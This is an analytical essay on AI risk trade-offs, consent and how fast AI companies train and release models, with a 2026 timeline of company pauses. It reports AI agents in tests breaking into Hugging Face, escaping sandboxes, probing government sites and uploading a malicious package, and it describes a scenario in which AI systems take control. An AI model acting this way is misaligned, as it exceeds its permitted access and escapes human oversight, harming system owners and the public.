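Being willing to accept a high risk also doesn't justify failing to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that a person would pay about $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. In most of the cases he considers, this would justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on making AI safer, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

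### Why a bigger utopia does not by itself favour haste

A company that has built a powerful model usually has to choose between releasing it now and releasing it later. A better promised future does not necessarily make release more urgent. A simplified example, which comes from neither Bostrom nor Jones, shows why.

Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of losing everything. Suppose also that a year's delay forfeits 0.8 per cent of the benefit, because 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population in a year, and the dead cannot enjoy utopia. Call the benefit *B*. Launching now is worth 0.8 × *B* on average. Launching in a year, when the risk is *x*, is worth (1 − *x*) × 0.992 × *B*. Waiting is better if

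(1 − *x*) × 0.992 × *B* > 0.8 × *B*, or *x* < about 19.4 per cent.

If a year of safety work can lower the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to below 19.4, people should wait, whether utopia is slightly better than the present or a million times better. A better utopia increases the loss from a year's delay and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion.

The starting risk matters much more. If it is only 1 per cent, a year's work has to bring it below about 0.2 per cent to be worth the delay. The case for moving quickly therefore gets stronger as AI becomes safer. A company could strengthen that case with test results showing that the risk is low, but not with a more inspiring essay about the benefits.

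The example ignores the value of the ordinary year that people live while they wait. Bostrom includes it, so in his model the size of the benefit does not cancel completely. His condition is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*),

where *s* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Say that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If success would give people 60 years, they should wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. If it would give them 1,400, they should launch at about 19 per cent. If it would let them live for ever, the figure rises by only about another half a percentage point. Bostrom finds the same levelling off for quality of life. Once the future is clearly much better than the present, making it 1,000 or 10,000 times better has little further effect, and what matters is the chance of getting there.

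By Bostrom's formula, the best delay is less than ten years for most starting levels of risk. Long delays make sense only if the risk is very high and safety work is making moderate progress. If progress is fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while people continue to die. When safety work removes just 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best by the formula even with a risk of extinction as high as 69 per cent.

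That result shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom treats the speed of safety progress as a fact about the world, but companies partly choose it when they decide how many people and computers to assign to safety research. A company that neglected this research would make slow progress and could then cite that as a reason to launch.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. He has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year to get an average of 40 more years of life from a constant rate. The real figure is about 0.8 per cent, because most people alive today are not old. With the real figure and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, his formula gives a launch when the risk falls to about 6 per cent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay grows from about eight months to several years. The delay would be a little shorter than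 a simple calculation gives, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date can't be set in advance, because the best plan is to launch soon if the system passes and wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

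He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If governments impose one too early, people may refuse a later one that would have done more good. Development may move to less careful countries or to the military, and a temporary ban may become permanent. He is more favourable to the leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which is at the short end of the pauses he thinks would help.

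### Ten million years of patience

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom had considered the same trade-off and firmly favored safety. He reached that conclusion by taking an impersonal view, which counts even the value of future lives that may never come to exist. His 2026 paper instead takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever is decided.

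In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most cautious figures. Despite this apparent case for haste, he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is one per cent of a billion, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny part of what extinction would lose entirely.

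In the example with a 20 per cent risk, a year's delay would then lose about a billionth of the benefit instead of 0.8 per cent. Waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The 2003 essay also anticipated the 2026 paper. In it, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people now alive would die of old age first. So he has not necessarily changed his mind. In 2026 he deferred the impersonal view to later work and said that his results did not support any particular policy on their own.

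The grandest visions, with trillions of descendants among the stars, are reasons for patience. The more modest promise that people who are ill today might live to see a cure is a reason to hurry, and if a vision makes an AI company hurry, that promise is probably why. Amodei illustrates it with his father's death.

### Which living people, and what they want

A person-affecting view counts all eight billion people alive, so it is not selfish. But Bostrom mostly works with averages, which can hide how unevenly benefits and harms are distributed. In a footnote, he allows the risk in his model to stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, the 97 per cent limit would also permit a launch that was certain to kill almost 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would accept. Jones acknowledges a similar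 problem in his own model, which treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people would see a difference, and that this could lead to lower limits.

The models also assume that every survivor benefits. If only half of them received the treatment for ageing, the average remaining life after a successful launch would still be 720 years, so Bostrom's limit would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. Yet the untreated half would have faced the same chance of death without any benefit. How much risk each person has reason to accept therefore depends heavily on the leaders' plans for distributing the benefits, which are among the vaguest parts of their essays.

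Even if everyone benefits, some people have more reason to hurry than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier than averages across the population suggest. Healthy, prosperous critics of AI should take this argument seriously, though it is weaker if there is another way to help the same people.

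Bostrom accepts that if a treatment for ageing arrived without AGI, or people could see one coming, it could make sense to wait as long as 50 years for superintelligence to become safe. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because drugs have to go through trials and then reach billions of patients. The same delays would slow down any cures that superintelligence discovered. His argument matters for AI companies that advertise the medical value of their present models, because the more those models can do for patients, the less reason there is to take a large risk for something more powerful.

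Jones gives death a utility of zero, and in Bostrom's models failure means death. Neither includes an outcome that people would find worse than dying, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the machines. Adding even a small chance of such an outcome would lower the limits on acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable probability of misalignment.

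In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström thinks the calculations ignore what people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects them to dismiss the question as absurd rather than name 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He cites no survey, but it is a reasonable guess. People who refuse the trade needn't be misjudging the probabilities, since many of them want humanity to continue after they are gone.

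Bostrom expects people's concern for one another to roughly balance out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This cannot be right for people who are not yet born, because many living people care about them and they cannot care about anyone in return. Someone who cares about future generations can be noticeably more patient without adopting the whole impersonal view. If they gave those generations as much weight in total as everyone alive today, the loss from a year's delay in the example above would fall by half, to 0.4 per cent, and waiting would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 19.7 per cent.

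### Who agreed to the risk

A heart patient can choose whether to have surgery, but when a company launches a dangerous AI system, a few people decide for everyone, including those who would have refused. James Watson made much the same objection in the 1973 argument over the dangers of cancer research.

Häggström's 2025 paper opens by imagining a taxi passenger riding with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman's decision about releasing GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model, although Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people who would bear the risk. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thinks the number of lives at stake more than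 offsets this.

It is hard to say what asking eight billion people for consent would mean. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each person on Earth could veto a technology, Häggström writes, no large project would ever go ahead, and the progress that made societies rich would stop. He therefore asks instead for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he writes that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist".

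No institution could hold the vote he proposes, and a majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for others, since patients who are dying now have not agreed to the delay. By Bostrom's own reasoning, a young and healthy majority would have a personal interest in a longer delay than an old or sick minority would.

Even so, a vote would be fairer than the present arrangement. Bostrom observes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", and that some may want AGI sooner for these reasons or for influence. The people who now set the level of risk therefore have a personal reason, which most voters lack, to set it too high. A company deciding alone can also rely on its own guess about the risk, whereas if it needed consent to a 10 per cent risk, it would have to show people where the figure came from.

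Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei, whom he considers driven more by glory and ambition than by money. But he offers no evidence that Amodei has used the paper, and AI companies were already justifying speed without a formula before Bostrom published one.

### Whether future AIs are among the beneficiaries

All the limits above treat human extinction as the loss of everything that matters. Someone who thought AI systems could be happy might disagree. Replacing humanity with a vast number of contented machines could count as a success on an impersonal view that included their happiness. Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out the moral status of digital minds, along with other questions he considers harder to deal with.

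In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that people inside AI companies might act on total utilitarianism. This theory holds that the right action is whichever produces the largest sum of well-being, regardless of species. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, a consistent utilitarian would give them most of the world's resources. Hendrycks accepts that the people he criticizes may not want humans to die out, but he fears that some would risk human survival if guaranteeing it meant giving up the chance of an enormous amount of AI happiness.

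Hendrycks describes how this could happen. The public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge of society. Utilitarian employees believe their AI systems would govern better and that the vote would lock in a worse future, so they release systems able to take control. Hendrycks calls the influence of these employees an "insider threat".

As evidence, Hendrycks cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Critch thinks about another 5 per cent accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He regards the movement as close to utilitarianism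 and says its members also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

He then turns to philosophers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman discussed a compromise in which AI systems with a great capacity for happiness would get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If happy AI systems replaced humanity, only the hx-risk would have occurred.

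This evidence shows that the idea exists and that people close to the companies know it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the staff would do. Critch's percentages are one researcher's estimates for a whole profession, and Hendrycks does not explain how Critch arrived at them. Amodei shared a house with an effective altruist in 2016, but that does not make him a total utilitarian. Two of the writers Hendrycks quotes on handing control to AI have worked at Forethought, a research organisation that does not build AI. Hendrycks gives no example of a utilitarian employee who weakened a safety rule or hurried a release because of AI happiness.

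The most explicit statements come from people with other reasons for welcoming AI successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone and took over. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Hendrycks puts both men in a separate group that values intelligence more than well-being and that he considers less influential. Companies may also dislike such talk. Michael Druggan announced that he had left his job at xAI over his posts on the subject.

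Utilitarians have a good reply to part of the charge. An AI system that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals its training gave it, and we have no reason to expect those goals to include human or machine happiness. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can feel anything, or whether their lives would be pleasant if they could. A total utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy minds therefore needs alignment to be solved first, just as someone who cares only about people does.

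The argument of *Astronomical Waste* adds to this reply. Suppose humans would account for only one ten-thousandth of the value of a future shared with AI, which is their share of resources in Bostrom and Shulman's compromise. If that future lasted a billion years, saving humanity would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. A total utilitarian who rushed and got humanity killed would be wrong by her own standards.

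The reply does not cover the case of the public vote, because the utilitarian employee in that case is not in a hurry. She believes that permanent human control would lose most of the future's value, and that waiting would not solve this problem. She would have to be very confident that the AI systems are conscious, happy and wise, but someone who had spent years building them might well be. Axios reported two months later that some Anthropic staff wished to hand authority to AI, which makes the scenario a little less far-fetched, although their reported reasons were about better decisions for people.

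The reaction within effective altruism was not entirely hostile. A forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, calls Hendrycks's description of the movement fair and says its members need to be ready to answer him. One possible answer is that an unwelcome conclusion does not make a theory false. Giving equal weight to everyone's interests, whatever their group, is also a reason to oppose slavery, a conclusion many slave owners found unwelcome. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. Eigenism gives people a reason to oppose replacing humanity with machines, but it could also excuse an AI company's staff for caring less about strangers in distant countries, who would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

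Hendrycks wants the American government to consider blocking the influence of utilitarians at AI companies once AI can do more of the research. To do this, the government would have to find out what employees believe about moral philosophy, which they can easily hide. If he is right about who leads alignment work at these companies, the government would also be removing many of the people whose job is to prevent the catastrophe he fears.

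## How fast to build and release

In practice, an AI company makes three decisions about speed for each generation of models: when to train it, when to let its own staff use it, and when to release it to the public. Bostrom and Jones treat the launch of a dangerous AI as one decision, but a company can hurry one of these steps while slowing another. A company that says it is slowing down therefore has to specify which steps it is slowing.

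### Training, internal use and release

Training starts with pretraining, a long run in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. It can already cause harm during this stage by breaking out of the computers it practises on. A thief can also copy its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

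A company can use a new model internally to speed up work on the next one. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, up from less than 10 per cent before early 2025, according to company figures summarised by Fudan University. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in the same period of 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

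Releasing a model gives criminals and careless users access to it, but it is also when most patients, scientists and customers start to benefit. The hope of curing diseases is therefore a direct reason to give medical researchers an existing model. It is a less direct reason to train a stronger model, and an even less direct one to use that stronger model to speed up AI research, because patients benefit only if all the later steps go well.

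### Why a better future might call for haste

The simplest argument for speed is that every delay lets people die whom AI could have saved. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder" in his manifesto, and Amodei makes the same point more gently when writing about his father. The main objection is that a delay can save more lives than it loses if it makes a catastrophe less likely, as the example of a year's wait showed. The argument also assumes that a delay in training a model delays medical progress by the same amount. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, a model that arrives six weeks late may not delay anyone's cure.

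A different argument, made in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), is that releasing AI gradually gives people and institutions time to understand it, adapt to it and write rules. This works if the early mistakes are small and reversible, which Facebook's in Myanmar were not. The argument also supports small steps without justifying quick ones, since a company could take the same steps at half the speed and give everyone twice as long to learn from each.

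Anthropic relies most on the argument that a careful company has to stay near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its good practices attract staff its rivals also want. When recruits join because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

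Amodei himself admits the main objection, that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it has less need to be first. Its lead also draws the others into a race to superintelligence, which is hard to justify if even the best company's safety work is "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes.

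This third argument, that the most careful company should lead, depends little on a utopian vision. Someone who expected nothing good from AI could also make it if they were sure that others would build AI anyway. When a company gives this reason for hurrying, its beliefs about its competitors explain the hurry better than its hopes for humanity do.

### What came before each decision

If visions determine how fast companies build and release, companies should speed up or slow down when their leaders' hopes change. The table lists the main decisions since April 2025. An event just before a decision did not necessarily cause it, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

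| Date | Decision | Speed affected | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones | Release | A rival's move: DeepSeek's strong open model in January |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back models whenever it can't guarantee safeguards in advance | Training and release | Rapid progress by rivals |
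| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training | An incident: its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises to admit outside evaluators | None immediately | The same incident, a resignation and pressure from Congress |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Training | An incident: a second escape from a sandbox |
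| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Release | Preparations to sell shares to the public |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait before new models help with AI research | Training and internal use | Its stock market debut and an election that gave Democrats control of Congress |

None of these decisions followed a new vision. Altman and Amodei published their best-known accounts of the future in 2024, and Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay did not prompt OpenAI or Anthropic to act.

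### Promises that depended on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

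The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once they can get it elsewhere. This is partly true, but a second unsafe model reaches new users, and if several companies have the same clause, each can cite another's lapse to justify its own. OpenAI had changed its plans quickly in response to a competitor that January. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

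Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in early 2026. The policy had committed the company not to train models beyond a certain level without safety measures in place, and to hold back a release if it could not guarantee those measures in advance. Rubio-Licht reports in *AI's utopian promise masks a race for power* that the company removed these pledges, and quotes what Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that holding back from training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

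Rubio-Licht connects the change to the industry's promises of prosperity, arguing that companies use them to justify speed and the power it brings. But Kaplan's explanation is about rivals and does not mention prosperity. It makes sense for a company that wants to cure diseases, one that wants revenue, or one that is simply afraid of what less careful developers will do. His words are better evidence for the influence of competition than of a utopian vision.

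The revised policy kept a narrower promise. If Anthropic is ahead and can't show that it has contained a catastrophic risk, it should delay, but only until it loses its lead. Amodei had already taken a similar view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian governments would carry on.

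### After the break-ins

That summer, several companies' models attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library for the programming language Python. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

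Slower public release would not have prevented these break-ins, and the public could learn from them only if the companies disclosed them.

On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and improved its security. But agents got out of a secure sandbox again in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

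On 23 October, OpenAI announced that frontier (most advanced) models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it added that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews separate the questions of how fast to build a model, use it internally and release it, which gives the company two more chances to stop.

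In both cases, agents escaped, OpenAI paused, and then it changed its security. Altman's account of a good future stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the company paused in August and September but not in June. Commercial pressure might explain why the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, but a long pause would also have been hard to justify if the engineers had fixed the fault. The first repair failed, which suggests that they restarted too early at least once.

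Releases slowed less than training did. In early September, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, especially on cybersecurity (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The delay can't have lasted long, because by 17 November the research group Epoch AI had published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The call of 12 September

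Amodei moved towards a slower pace in stages. In June he compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, because he thought AI was moving too fast for them (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In July he and more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists critics who objected that the signers were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

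*We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for going further. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also thought the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

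He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Whether he is right about the effect of a delay does not depend on how valuable the future he hopes for would be.

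His plan had three steps. Companies would first give evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which did not by itself slow anything.

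Dario Amodei's competitors agreed with him within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" after an hour and that Altman followed ninety minutes later. That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, which went furthest. He said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and that the company would admit evaluators too.

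In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI had raised $110 billion from private investors earlier in the year, so it could afford to wait, and the delay may not show that it put safety ahead of money.

Politics may explain why they all agreed so quickly. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could respond. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that public restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. That explanation fits Altman and Musk better than Amodei, who had signed the July statement before Coxon resigned.

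David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

### What Anthropic did next

At first, Anthropic kept releasing models. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, above every other model it had tested.

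Anthropic was offering the best model on the market less than two months after asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and Anthropic may have trained the model largely before he wrote the essay. Anthropic's shares began trading later in the month of the model's release, and a new leading model can only have helped to sell them.

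On 30 November Amodei announced steps that did affect training and internal use. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had held back general release of new frontier models until it improved its software for detecting misuse, and had limited internal use of one model until it could test that model further.

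Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, researchers may not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Smaller research projects continue during the pretraining delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

He presented these steps as a start on a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

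- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without people. One way to do this is a waiting period, which Amodei would set at 60 to 90 days to begin with.
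- The law would also moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

By early December, Anthropic had carried out some of its part. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the industry in an agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence. The pretraining delay was under way, but the law did not exist. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected President Trump to veto any AI regulation they passed.

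Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. That distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses and makes it more likely to have been a decision made on principle. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

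Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that morning, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price can move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. They may have expected the company to catch up, or thought that customers and regulators would reward its caution. The delay was therefore not a clear case of Anthropic acting against its financial interest.

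### The same hopes at a slower pace

Amodei opens both of his essays on pacing with medicine. In September he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases and bring "a world of abundance", and in November he wrote that he had started out as a biologist looking for treatments. He had the same hopes in January, when he thought that substantially slowing AI was untenable. Because those hopes didn't change, they can't explain why he changed his mind about slowing AI. The explanation must be something that changed between January and September.

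Amodei says he changed his estimate of the danger and his view of what researchers could do with extra time. By September, Anthropic had also moved ahead in the race, and a leader has more to gain from a slower race. The dates fit either explanation, and neither involves a new vision of the future.

His hopes may still limit how far he is willing to slow down. In November he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the second reason is utopian, and he might well reject a halt for the other two alone.

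Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he does not dispute that AI could do a great deal of good. His main disagreement with Dario Amodei is over how hard alignment is. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, while Amodei expects a year or two to make a large difference.

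Amodei's hopes also help him persuade people. Someone who asks an industry to slow down has to show that he is not its enemy, and Amodei does so by promising cures. Mowshowitz finds these hopeful openings the most frustrating part of the essays, because Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even so, the essays are evidence against the simple claim that a utopian vision makes its holder hurry, because Amodei was the one who asked for delay, though he has as strong a personal reason for haste as any of the leaders.

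### How much the plan binds, and whom it serves

Lifland and his colleagues used their own forecasting model to estimate what Anthropic's steps would achieve. The results are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
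| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

They estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and better methods make the postponed run more productive when it starts. Amodei's claim that six weeks is substantial and Lifland's estimate can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals but a very small part of the time Lifland thinks alignment needs.

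The voluntary steps are also much weaker than the law Amodei proposes. Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends for legislation. He explains the gap by saying that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors waited none might fall behind. Kaplan gave much the same reason for dropping the earlier promises, and it means the voluntary part of the plan will stay small as long as the companies are in close competition.

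Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was in the lead when Amodei made them. He says Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so only its rivals would have to pay for new procedures. Karpf would rather the government used the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, who has pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

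In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) believes that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, but notes that pacing also solves several business problems for the leading companies. Models have improved so quickly that they have created gaps, which he calls overhangs, such as the one between what the models can do and what people have learned to do with them. A slower pace would give the companies time to close these gaps. He had earlier made a similar point about Anthropic's safety beliefs in general, which he considers genuine but also convenient, because they give the company permission to pursue very ambitious commercial goals.

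China makes a similar complaint, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wants to combine slower progress at home with tighter controls on the chips, data centres and model outputs that Chinese companies can use. If both parts worked, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. He defends this as a condition of slowing down at all, since he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland replies that the lead is far too short for the delay safety requires, so the plan depends on an agreement with China even though it is designed to hold China back.

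Amodei may still be sincere. A leader who wanted only to protect his company's position would ask for rules that bind everyone and do little on his own, but so would a sincere leader who feared that less careful rivals would overtake him. Anthropic's next decision may help show which kind of leader he is. Amodei has said that he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, waiting longer will harm Anthropic's competitive position far more than the first six weeks did.

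## Whether a good outcome is treated as certain

Amodei has said that he will extend the training delay in January if safety work hasn't gone well enough. That makes sense only if he thinks the outcome is still open. If AI were bound to turn out well, waiting would just leave people ill for longer, and if it were bound to end in disaster, a few more weeks would hardly matter. Yet Amodei has also called the arrival of powerful AI inevitable, which readers could easily take to mean that he assumes it will go well.

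### Four claims about the future

"Inevitable" can describe AI's arrival or its results. People who discuss the future of AI often run together four claims:

- Powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does.
- Its results will be good by default, meaning without any special effort.
- Its results depend on the choices people make.
- Its results depend on one particular company taking part.

Someone can consistently believe that nobody can stop AI and that people's choices will decide how it turns out, just as a weather forecaster can be certain that a hurricane will reach the coast and still think the number of deaths depends on whether people leave in time. Believing that AI will turn out well by default is harder to reconcile with believing that the outcome depends on choices, though a person might hold both views by expecting AI to go well unless somebody does something unusually stupid.

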